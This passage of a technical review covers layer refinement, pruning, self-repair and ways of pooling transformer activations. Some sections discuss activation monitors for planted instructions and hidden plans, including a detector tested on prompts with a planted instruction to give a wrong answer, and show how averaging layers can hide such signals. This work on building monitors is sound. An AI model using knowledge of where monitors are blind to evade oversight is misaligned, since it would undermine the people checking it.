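Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these tests to twelve Qwen 2.5 models. They called the layer where refinement begins the "effective depth", which is unrelated to the CKA measure of the same name. They located it in three ways: where the updates switch from opposing the state to reinforcing it, where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum, and where their top five tokens first overlap by more than 0.3. The table gives this layer's position as a share of the network's depth, measured on school mathematics. In each cell, the first figure is for the ordinary instruction-tuned model and the second is for a version trained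 on long written reasoning.

| Model | Layers | Change of sign | KL divergence halved | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75%, 61% | 82%, 7% | 86%, 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75%, 61% | 93%, 89% | 96%, 93% |
| 14B | 48 | 69%, 65% | 88%, 83% | 96%, 94% |
| 32B | 64 | 73%, 67% | 92%, 88% | 95%, 92% |

Larger models used more layers before refinement began, but these made up roughly the same share of the total. Reasoning training did not move the start of refinement deeper. Hu and colleagues infer that reasoning models do better because they write out more steps, rather than computing more deeply at each token. Task difficulty also made little difference. In the 32B instruction-tuned model, the change of sign came at layer 43 for both everyday sentence completion and mathematics contest problems.

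The three measures disagree about where refinement begins. In that same model, they differ by 14 layers on school mathematics (46 against 60). The 7% in the first row is probably an artefact, since the same model gave 75% and 89% on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The measures can support the claim that nothing changes drastically with size or training, but they aren't precise enough for choosing which layers to pool.

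Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, ran similar tests on seven families of models trained on proteins, several of which do not predict tokens from left to right. Skipping late layers usually had little effect on later computation in these models too. In ESM3, however, the weakest effects were mainly in the early layers.

### Loss falls roughly as the inverse of depth

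The skipping experiments suggest refinement but cannot separate smooth motion from averaging. Liu and colleagues approached this question through the loss. They fitted

loss = c_m/m^α + c_L/L^β + c_D/D^γ + loss_0

to 203 data points reconstructed from the Chinchilla models, a set of language models that DeepMind trained in 2022 to study scaling. Here m is the width of the residual stream, L the number of layers and D the amount of training text. The last term is the loss that no model can avoid. The fitted exponent for depth was β = 1.2 ± 0.3. With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of layers would halve the part of the loss that comes from limited depth. This fits averaging and is six standard errors below the 3 that smooth motion predicts.

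The first and last layers turn the state much further than the others, so Liu and colleagues also fitted the loss as a function of L − 2. The exponent became 1.1 ± 0.2, even closer to 1. But the formula is an assumption, and the Chinchilla models generally get wider as they get deeper, which makes the effects of width and depth hard to separate.

The states gave further evidence. In Pythia 410M, 99.6% of tokens received updates of similar size throughout the middle layers. Most of the exceptions Liu and colleagues checked were first tokens of documents, whose states hardly change after the early layers. Across Pythia models of different depths L, the average angle between neighbouring states in the middle of the network fell roughly in proportion to 1/L. In the orthogonal-update baseline it would fall only as 1/√L, so addition alone doesn't explain the faster fall. Neighbouring updates were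 only weakly correlated, which is evidence against the states moving smoothly from layer to layer.

To interpret these numbers, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks without attention to imitate a 128-layer "teacher" network. The students had 6 to 48 layers. When every layer of the teacher was identical, so that its states moved smoothly, the students' exponent started near 1 and approached 3 as training converged. When the teacher's layers were independent, the exponent stayed near 1 and the students' neighbouring updates were almost at right angles, as in the language models.

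The weak correlation between updates is more important evidence against smooth motion than the exponent is. An exponent near 1 does not rule out smooth motion, because students of a smooth teacher also showed one when the teacher's predictions were sharply peaked and training had not converged. Next-token predictions are often sharply peaked too.

Averaging doesn't fit perfectly either. If layers made the same change with independent errors, the cosine between their updates would be slightly positive. But in five of the seven model families in the layer correction study, the cosine between neighbouring updates was about −0.2. Liu and colleagues also say they cannot rule out other mechanisms with the same exponent.

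### Evidence that layers build on each other

Some computations in transformers clearly need several layers in a fixed order. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. An attention head in one layer records at each token which token came before it, and a head in a later layer needs that record to find what followed the current token last time. Csordás and colleagues found signs of such mechanisms in Llama 3.1 70B when they removed one layer's update from the input of a later layer while keeping the outputs of the layers between them unchanged. For a few pairs of layers, some of them far apart, this strongly changed the later layer's output.

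They accept that known circuits, including the addition circuits that Lindsey and colleagues traced in 2025, combine simple operations into more complex ones. They consider it unproven that models can compose more flexibly, feeding the result of one complex mechanism into another only when a problem requires it.

Two-hop questions provide some evidence that later layers build on earlier ones. To name the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model could first retrieve France and then the euro. According to *Turbo Connection* (2026), Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that models handle the first hop in lower layers and the second in higher ones. The paper also cites work by Wang and colleagues in which intensive training on such tasks strengthened intermediate results in the middle layers, and later layers then used those results.

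*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) challenged the finding that harder problems use no more layers than easier ones. It pointed out that both earlier studies averaged their measures over all the tokens of an answer. A model that writes a long answer can also spread the steps over many tokens, so no single token needs much depth. The paper therefore used short family stories with one-token answers. For example, if John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Each story required two to ten such relations.

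In most of the smaller models, easy and hard stories looked alike under the logit lens. But in four of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. The researchers also copied states from one version of a story into another to trace where a relation influenced the answer. The models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens when the chains of relations were longer.

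Curth and colleagues call this evidence limited. It was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models that they fine-tuned on the stories, especially when the fine-tuning did not preserve the models' general language ability. Csordás and colleagues saw little change when they fine-tuned a Llama model on arithmetic, but small transformers that they trained on arithmetic from scratch used more depth for later steps. The architecture therefore allows layers to build on each other, but ordinary training on text seems to encourage this only weakly.

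In almost every model, the total probability of family words fell again near the end, so the late layers did not simply sharpen the answer in these stories. The most extreme case was Phi-4-Reasoning, where the logit lens gave up to 50% accuracy on ten-relation stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last. The final prediction was often a blank line to fill in, probably because the researchers did not use the prompt format the model was trained on.

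The two sets of findings are compatible if layers form groups. Liu and colleagues suggest this after tracing how Pythia 12B completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the landmark's name, restored one state at a time, and found two groups of layers where this could recover the answer. The earlier group retrieves facts about the Space Needle, and the later one extracts the city. Layers within a group could average their errors while the second group builds on the first. Averages over millions of ordinary tokens would mostly show the refinement within groups, while a few well-chosen questions would show the composition between them.

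### What each account implies for pooling

Smooth motion would make pooling safest. For three neighbouring layers, the average state is

(h_(l−1) + h_l + h_(l+1))/3 = h_l + (f_(l+1) − f_l)/3.

The average would be nearly the same as the middle state if the two updates were nearly equal, but the measured updates are closer to perpendicular. For perpendicular updates of equal length, the average differs from the middle state by almost half the length of an update (√2/3 = 0.47). This difference is small compared with the state but large compared with a signal that a single layer wrote.

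Under the averaging account, in which each layer adds a noisy estimate of the same signal, a probe does better on the last state of a group than on the mean of the group's states. Merging noisy estimates usually reduces the noise, but the residual stream has already merged them by addition. Suppose each of 32 updates contains the same signal plus independent noise. The final state weights every update equally, while the average of the 32 states weights the first update 32 times as heavily as the last, so the average has a signal-to-noise ratio about 13% lower. Pooling the states therefore loses some accuracy and saves no more storage than keeping only the last one.

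Composition makes pooling risky. An intermediate result such as "France" need not appear in the answer, and the model may not use it after the second hop. The signal would then be transient, and averaging over many layers would dilute it. A monitor for hidden plans would have the same problem if the plan were an intermediate step.

If layers form groups, it is safest to merge only layers in the same group. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with little loss, and that the loss grows as the layers' states become less alike. Testing a lens on other layers is therefore a practical way to look for groups, though it only covers information about the next token.

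They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some with a planted instruction to print a wrong answer, and recorded the tuned lens's probability for every option at every layer. A detector trained only on normal prompts separated them from prompts with the planted instruction almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. Because it kept each layer's values separate, it could use the order in which the prediction changed, which averaging over layers would erase. But a detector that used the full state at one middle layer did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks, so covering more layers did not always make up for reducing each one to a few probabilities.

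## What happens when layers are removed, skipped or swapped

If neighbouring layers refine the same prediction, a model should still work without one of them. Researchers test this by deleting or reordering the layers of a trained model and measuring how much worse it performs. The results depend heavily on the task. Some models with a quarter of their layers removed answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but can hardly solve school mathematics problems.

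### The interventions

Deleting layer l means setting h_l = h_(l−1). This removes the update f_l from the sum, so the next layer receives the state from one layer earlier than usual. Deleting the n layers after layer l sets h_(l+n) = h_l. Exiting the model early at layer l deletes every layer above l and sends h_l straight to the output layer, which gives the same prediction as the logit lens.

Swapping two neighbours keeps both layers but runs the later one first. Let h be the state that enters the pair, f what layer l writes when it receives h, and g what layer l+1 would write if it received h. With J_l and J_(l+1) as the two layers' Jacobians, the state after the pair changes by approximately

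- −f − J_(l+1) f if we delete layer l,
- J_l g − J_(l+1) f if we swap the two layers.

Deleting a layer removes its entire contribution, f, to the residual stream. Swapping two layers keeps both contributions and changes only how each layer responds to the other, so it should do less damage as long as those responses are weak.

In the three-layer example, layer 2 responds strongly to layer 1 because layer 2 cancels the cue that layer 1 wrote. If we swap the two layers, there is no cue for layer 2 to cancel, so it writes (1, 0). Layer 1 then writes (1, 2), and layer 3 receives (4, 2), which still contains the cue, instead of (4, 0).

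### Image networks and the first transformer tests

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from image classifiers. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, removing any layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, removing one made no noticeable difference unless that block reduced the image's resolution. Removing ten random blocks still left the error rate at only about 0.2, and shuffling the blocks also raised the error rate gradually.

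Veit and colleagues explained this by counting paths. A signal can pass through each block or skip it, so 54 blocks allow 2⁵⁴ paths, and deleting ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴, or about one in a thousand of the original paths. They concluded that the paths depend little on one another, like the members of an ensemble. The count describes the network only loosely, because the blocks are nonlinear and the output isn't a sum with one term per path.

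Belrose and colleagues repeated the single-layer test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer hardly raised perplexity.

### Block Influence

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turned similarity between states into a rule for choosing which layers to delete. The Block Influence of layer l is

BI_l = 1 − average of cos(h_(l−1), h_l),

where the average runs over the tokens of some unlabelled text. A low score means that the layer hardly turns the state. The method ranks all layers once and deletes those with the lowest scores.

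Addition alone makes this score fall with depth, from 0.29 at layer 2 to 0.016 at layer 32 in the orthogonal-update baseline. The score can also be low when a layer erases a signal. In the earlier example, the layer that erased a cue spread over 1,000 coordinates would score only 0.005.

Deleting 10 of the 40 layers in Llama 2 13B lowered its MMLU score from 55.0 to 52.2 according to the introduction of *ShortGPT*, or to 54.7 according to its main results. Removing 27% of the 7B version's parameters lowered its MMLU score only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. The pruned 7B model kept 86% of its average performance over 13 tests, so the average doesn't reveal that it failed almost completely at summarising. The pruned 13B model did much better on XSum, scoring 17.6 compared with 23.5 before pruning.

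### Deleting whole blocks

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed one continuous block at a time. For each possible block of n layers, they measured the angle between the last token's state before and after the block:

d = arccos(cos(h_l, h_(l+n))) / π.

They deleted the block with the smallest d, reasoning that the next layer would then receive nearly its usual input. They then briefly fine-tuned the model to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut. They expected early deletions to do more harm because the error would pass through more of the remaining layers.

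MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as the block of removed layers grew, then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The fall came after removing about 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. After fine-tuning, the loss on ordinary web text rose slowly with every layer removed, without a similar jump, so the model was changing even while its MMLU accuracy stayed flat.

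A group of similar layers may also do work that fewer layers could do. In *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026) replaced each such group in image models with a single trained layer. This halved the models' depth, and they remained competitive with the originals on natural images. Similarity was a good guide to which layers could be compressed, but the replacement layer still had to do the group's work.

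### Swapping and the four proposed stages

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer and swapped each neighbouring pair in turn in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and measured the effects on a million tokens of text. Without fine-tuning, the altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. In the middle of the network, swaps did less damage than deletions, as the approximation above predicts.

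Both ends of the network were more fragile. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust because its training randomly switched off parts of the network and because each of its layers has fewer parameters, but they did not isolate the cause.

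They combined these results with measurements of attention, neurons and the logit lens into a hypothesis of four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; deletion is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the text | Earlier studies could probe more properties here; the logit lens hardly approaches the final prediction |
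| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Suppress leftover features and unlikely tokens | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The third stage is named for the idea that many components contribute to predicting the next token, so losing one matters little. In one test, probes that read several neurons together predicted whether a word would end in "-ing" better than probes that read one. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative. The stages overlap, and averages over many tokens can hide effects on particular kinds of token.

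If the stages are right, stopping the model halfway should work badly, because it has computed the features but not yet the prediction. The available evidence supports this. Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers but kept the last one, and without fine-tuning, accuracy fell quickly towards guessing. With fine-tuning, this simple method nearly matched choosing the layers by angle. Men and colleagues found that deleting only the last layer of Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, and that almost all of the damage came from losing its MLP.

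### Mathematics and long answers

Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations for why pruning harms some tasks. The deeper layers could be needed for reasoning, or for writing many tokens before answering. In Llama 2 70B, any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to an everyday scene and requires no writing. Scores on a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning held up as well as scores on the ordinary version. They took these results as initial evidence that the deeper layers are needed for reasoning. But writing out the reasoning lowered the unpruned model's MMLU score from about 69% to 43%, so this version is a poor test of whether a pruned model can still use a long answer.

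Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Deleting certain single layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test, though these layers differed between models and tasks. Summaries stayed mostly stable, except where the deletion disrupted text generation in general.

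To test arithmetic separately from writing, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and looked only at the first token of the answer. Llama's accuracy still dropped substantially when certain middle layers were removed. Removing layer 23 of Qwen caused many unbalanced parentheses in its code, although its text remained largely coherent. Removing a layer can therefore damage a specific skill while the model still writes fluently. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that more of Llama 3.1 8B's layers mattered for multiple-choice mathematics questions than for HellaSwag.

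Small errors also accumulate over long answers. If the chance of a fatal mistake is 0.01% per token, a 5,000-token solution has a 61% chance of avoiding one. At 0.1% per token, that chance is below 1%. This difference would barely affect scores on a multiple-choice test with one-token answers.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested two models that write long solutions, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. As they deleted layers from Qwen3-8B by Block Influence, its MMLU score declined slowly, but its accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition (AIME24) was near zero with a tenth of the layers gone. They then let the models think for between 512 and 8,192 tokens. With one layer missing, Qwen3-8B still generally did better with more thinking, but with two or three missing it hardly improved. Deleting just one layer badly hurt the smaller s1.1-7B, which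 often got stuck in loops and in one case kept repeating that 17 divides 83521 − 17.

Fine-tuning restores some of what pruning breaks. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers, then trained the pruned models on the original models' own solutions to GSM8K training problems:

| Model | GSM8K before pruning | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
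| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

Wang and colleagues likewise failed to restore the benefit of longer thinking with 10,000 training examples. Neither study rules out full recovery with much more training. However, Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 that had lost half its layers and then been trained on about 94 billion tokens, and it still scored only 23.9% on GSM8K.

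### Which layers are redundant depends on the measure

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, asked whether a layer is redundant in itself or only according to a particular measure. They removed seven or nine layers from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B without fine-tuning. They chose the layers under two calibration settings, each with 64 samples. In the perplexity setting, they looked for the deletions that least harmed prediction on C4, a collection of web text. In the question setting, they looked for deletions that kept the right answers to common-sense questions much more likely than the wrong ones.

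Seven search methods were used to look for the best set of layers to delete in each setting. The simplest, one-shot search, scores each layer once and deletes those with the least effect. Greedy search deletes one layer at a time and retests the rest after each deletion. Beam search keeps the five best partial sets as it goes. The other four were a genetic algorithm, Bayesian optimisation, constrained binary optimisation and a method called fast-block-select.

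The perplexity setting mostly removed a continuous run of middle to late layers, while the question setting removed layers scattered more widely through the network. The table gives the one-shot results. Accuracy is the average over six tests of common sense, science and reading.

| Model | Layers removed | C4 perplexity, perplexity setting | C4 perplexity, question setting | Accuracy, perplexity setting | Accuracy, question setting |
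|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 8.31 | 8.31 | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| | 7 | 16.71 | 31.26 | 55.5% | 58.0% |
| | 9 | 23.25 | 97.16 | 54.8% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 8.37 | 8.37 | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| | 7 | 16.72 | 110.93 | 59.3% | 62.5% |
| | 9 | 22.71 | 336.24 | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 13.65 | 13.65 | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| | 7 | 22.20 | 4,883 | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| | 9 | 29.51 | 17,983 | 54.7% | 53.3% |

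Removing seven layers from Llama 3.1 8B doubled its perplexity when the layers were chosen with web text and raised it thirteenfold when they were chosen with questions, yet the second version answered more questions correctly. This advantage was not reliable, because in three of the six comparisons, choosing layers with questions led to lower accuracy on questions than choosing them with web text.

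Kim and colleagues conclude that the calibration setting matters more than the search method for perplexity and for which layers are removed, and that the two matter about equally for accuracy. Changing the setting moved average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, and changing the search method moved it by up to 7.5. In the perplexity setting, the search methods chose similar layers for the Llama models. On average, 63% of the layers chosen by either of two methods were chosen by both, compared with 36% for Qwen3.

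The conclusion is less clear in the question setting, where the choice of search method changed average perplexity more than tenfold in three of six cases. For Qwen3 with nine layers removed, average perplexity ranged from 61 to 54,071. Lower perplexity also didn't reliably mean better accuracy. Among the sets chosen for low perplexity, those with the lowest tended to have slightly worse accuracy, although seven methods are too few to establish a trend.

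The two settings differ in both their text and their measure of damage, so the study can't separate their effects on the selection. Each result also comes from a single random seed. Still, one comparison suggests the text matters even when the measure stays the same. When greedy search removed nine layers from Llama 3.1 8B, the model's perplexity on C4 was slightly lower than with one-shot search (21.71 against 22.71). But its perplexity on LAMBADA, which consists of passages from novels, was more than twice as high (93.28 against 41.02).

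The test used to choose which layers to delete also affects how much the deletion harms the model. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) measured how far a model's predictions moved when one layer's weights replaced another's, and when two layers exchanged places. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layer chosen by the exchange test raised perplexity by 2.5%, while deleting the one chosen by CKA raised it by 9.6%. With three layers deleted, the increases were 10.2% and 24.3%. The exchange test also led to much safer deletions than the replacement test in this model, but the two did about equally well in Llama 3.1 8B.

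### Why the damage from two deletions does not add

Suppose the damage is proportional to the squared length of whatever is missing from the final state. If we remove two updates f_a and f_b and everything else stays fixed, the damage is

‖f_a + f_b‖² = ‖f_a‖² + ‖f_b‖² + 2 f_a·f_b.

For two updates of length 1, the individual damages add up to 2. The joint damage is also 2 if the updates are at right angles, but it is 4 if they are identical and 1.6 if their cosine is −0.2.

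In a real model, each deletion also changes what the remaining layers write. If two layers can both supply the same fact, deleting either may be harmless while deleting both loses the fact. But if one layer erases what an earlier layer wrote, deleting only the later layer can do more damage than deleting both. In the three-layer example, deleting only layer 2 sends layer 3 the input (3, 2), which includes the cue that layer 3 has never received. Deleting layers 1 and 2 together sends it (2, 0), which after normalisation is the same as its usual input.

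Damage can still be nearly additive in some models. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) tested 3,018 deletions in three models that reconstruct 3D scenes from images. Most of the removable layers were early in these networks, with a smaller group near the end. When one early block was already gone, deleting a second added almost the same damage as deleting it from the intact model, with correlations of at least 0.97. This held within regions where a deletion did little harm. One-shot search assumes additivity, and its respectable results in the study by Kim and colleagues suggest that the assumption often works well enough for language models too, though it can't be relied on.

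### Self-repair

Later components often compensate for a missing one, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention sublayer with its output for an unrelated prompt, then measured how much every later sublayer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer.

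In some cases, a later attention sublayer contributed more than usual. Some late MLPs, which normally push the leading answer down, also pushed it down less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was never trained with components switched off, so self-repair does not require that kind of training.

An ablation, which removes a component or replaces its output, therefore measures something different from the component's normal contribution. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes after the component is removed and later components respond. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair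 accounts for the other 0.3, so the ablation alone shows less than half of the head's normal contribution.

Rushing and Nanda found that when a single attention head is removed, later components compensate for the loss. They observed this self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

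Part of the repair needs no active component at all. Removing a head usually shortens the final state, so the last normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the lengths before and after the removal, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

If a logit is 10, a direct effect of 0.5 disappears completely, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in length therefore offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism could explain about 30% of the self-repair they measured.

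Ablation can also overstate a layer's role. Deleting a layer gives later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on, and some of the damage comes from that mismatch. This would explain why brief fine-tuning helped so much when Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers. A large effect therefore does not show that the deleted layer held the lost ability, and a small effect is only weak evidence that the layer normally does little.

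### Removable layers can carry information

Suppose the task in the three-layer example is to tell nouns from verbs by the sign of the first number in the final state. Deleting layer 1 shortens the final state but leaves that sign unchanged, so layer 1 can be removed without affecting performance on this task. However, a probe can read the cue only from h_1.

Block Influence would not necessarily give a warning. Layer 1's score is 0.17 when the cue is present. If every state also had a third number fixed at 100, like the massive activations in real models, and the layers wrote the same updates, the score would fall to 0.00025 even though the cue would be exactly as easy to read.

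A model can do a task without a layer's update even when that layer's state holds everything the task requires. Deleting layer 3 leaves the sign of the first number unchanged, so its update is unnecessary. But h_3 still separates nouns from verbs perfectly, because it inherits that information from the embedding. A probe reads the whole state, so it can succeed even where deletion shows that the model doesn't need the update.

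The gap is wider for rare properties. If a layer matters only for the one prompt in 1,000 that contains a planted instruction, deleting it can change average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which few benchmarks could detect. A monitor built to catch that prompt might depend completely on that layer. To find out, a developer can leave the model intact, withhold the layer's activations from the monitor, and count how many planted instructions the monitor then misses.

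## What averaging and concatenating layers keep and lose

When a monitor reads many layers, the way it combines them determines which signals it can still detect. Subtracting one layer from another is very useful for detecting short-lived signals, but only some ways of combining layers allow it.

### The mean of the states

The update f_j is part of every state from h_j to h_L, which is L − j + 1 of the L states. The mean of the states is therefore

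(h_1 + ... + h_L)/L = h_0 + Σ_j ((L − j + 1)/L) f_j, with j running from 1 to L.

In a 32-layer model, the mean of the layer outputs contains the embedding and the first layer's update at full strength, the 17th layer's update at half strength and the last layer's update at 1/32. Averaging therefore gives more weight to the updates from earlier layers.

If layer j writes a vector s and layer k later removes it by writing −s, the weight left on s is

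(L − j + 1)/L − (L − k + 1)/L = (k − j)/L.

The mean over L layers keeps a fraction of a signal equal to the share of layers at which the signal was present. If a signal appears at one layer and the next layer removes it, the mean keeps 1/L of it, however early it appeared. Gradual fading loses nearly as much. If every later layer halves the signal, successive states contain 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the mean contains at most 2/L.

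Updates get longer in later layers, which partly offsets this bias toward early layers. If updates grow by 4.5% per layer, the rate at which states grow in GPT-2 XL, the last of 32 updates is 3.9 times as long as the first and contributes 12% as much to the mean, instead of 3%. The largest contribution then comes from around layer 10. Updates would have to grow by about 12% per layer for the last to contribute as much as the first.

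Growth also puts short-lived early signals at a disadvantage. A signal that makes up a tenth of the state at layer 1 is 3.9 times weaker in the mean than one that makes up a tenth of the state at layer 32. Dividing each state by its length before averaging removes this difference:

(1/L) Σ_l h_l / ‖h_l‖.

Dividing each layer's state by its length before averaging makes every layer count equally, but a signal present in only one of L layers still shrinks to 1/L of its share of that layer's state. The rescaling also removes part of the advantage that late updates gain from growth across layers, so the last update contributes only 6% as much as the first. It works badly at tokens with massive activations, because a few huge values determine the length and dividing by it shrinks all the other values. Standardising each coordinate separately avoids that problem.

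### Why a difference can beat an average

Averaging many measurements reduces noise only if their errors differ. Suppose a probe direction gives one reading at each of 32 layers, and a cue raises the reading by δ. Everything else that varies along this direction from text to text counts as noise. We assume the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at every layer and a correlation of ρ = 0.95 between any two layers. As before, detection depends on the ratio of the gap to the noise, which is δ for a single layer that contains the cue.

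The noise in the average of all L readings has a variance of

(L + L(L − 1)ρ)/L² = (1 + 31 × 0.95)/32 = 0.952,

and hence a standard deviation of 0.975. If the cue is present at every layer, the average still contains the full δ, and the ratio is δ/0.975 = 1.025δ. Reading 32 layers instead of one improves detection by 2.5%, and no other linear combination of the readings does better.

If the cue is present at only one layer, the average contains δ/32. The ratio is then (δ/32)/0.975, about 1/31 of the ratio from that layer alone.

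Subtracting a neighbouring layer without the cue from the layer with it leaves the gap at δ but cancels most of the noise. The remaining noise has variance 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 0.1 and standard deviation 0.316, so the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation is 3.2δ. Subtracting the average of all 31 other layers instead raises the ratio to 4.4δ, the best that any linear combination can achieve.

With δ = 2 and normally distributed noise, a threshold halfway between the two cases classifies 84% of texts correctly when applied to the layer with the cue. Such a threshold classifies 51% correctly when applied to the average of all layers, which is hardly better than guessing, and 99.9% when applied to the difference between neighbouring layers.

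The table shows how these ratios depend on the correlation, as multiples of δ.

| Noise correlation | Persistent cue, average of 32 layers | One-layer cue, average of 32 layers | One-layer cue, minus a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.66 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 3.16 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 7.07 |

High similarity between layers is a poor reason to average them, because when layers share nearly all their noise, averaging removes almost none of it. The same similarity makes differences between layers very informative. The difference between neighbouring states, h_k − h_(k−1), is the update f_k, so a probe on this difference tests what layer k wrote.

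The example is simplified. In real models, the correlation between layers falls with distance, so averaging distant layers can reduce noise by more than 2.5%. Noise also grows with depth. The designer has to know which layer carries the cue, and if the cue persists across layers, subtracting a neighbouring layer removes it along with the noise.

### Maximum and learned weights

Taking the maximum across layers keeps each coordinate's largest value. In the three-layer example, the maximum is (5, 2) with the cue and (5, 0) without it, so the cue survives in full even though layer 2 erases it. But if layer 1 had written the cue as −2 instead of 2, the maximum would be (5, 0) in both cases.

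The maximum also mixes layers. If every coordinate keeps its sign and grows in magnitude with depth, the positive coordinates come from the last layer and the negative ones from the first. A cue spread thinly over many coordinates is unlikely to set the maximum in any of them, because it shifts each coordinate less than that coordinate already varies between layers.

A learned weighted sum lets training choose how much each layer counts. The usual version, ScalarMix, which Vessio (2025), in *LAYA*, compared with other operations, is

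Σ_l α_l h_l, where α_l = exp(s_l) / Σ_i exp(s_i).

ScalarMix adds only one learned number s_l per layer. Training can put nearly all the weight on one layer, so a signal present in only that layer can survive. But the weight on the update f_j is α_j + ... + α_L, and since every α is positive, a later update can never get more weight than an earlier one. ScalarMix applied directly to the states therefore can't isolate a late update or subtract one layer's state from its neighbour's. Allowing negative weights would fix this, but each layer's weight would still apply to every direction, so subtracting neighbouring layers to find a short-lived signal would also cancel any persistent one.

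### Concatenation and its price

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, describe the mean across layers as a common way to summarise activations, but their own detector concatenates the attention outputs of a band of neighbouring layers. Concatenation itself discards nothing from the layers it includes. A linear probe on the concatenated states has a separate weight vector w_l for each layer, and writing each state as h_1 plus the later updates gives

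w_1·h_1 + ... + w_L·h_L = (w_1 + ... + w_L)·h_1 + (w_2 + ... + w_L)·f_2 + ... + w_L·f_L.

Every such probe is therefore also a linear probe on the first state and the later updates, and the reverse is also true. Applying v_1 to h_1 and v_2, ..., v_L to the updates is equivalent to using w_L = v_L and w_j = v_j − v_(j+1) for every earlier layer j. For example, reading f_2 alone along v takes w_1 = −v and w_2 = v.

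A probe on the concatenated states can compute the same things as a probe on the first state and the updates, but training may not find them equally easily. Most probes are trained with a penalty on the squared length of their weights. With concatenated states, reading one update takes two weight vectors, so the penalty is twice that for reading one state. With the first state and the updates, reading the final state takes the same vector L times, so in a 32-layer model the penalty is 32 times that for using the vector once. Concatenated states are therefore the safer choice when nobody knows whether the signal persists across layers.

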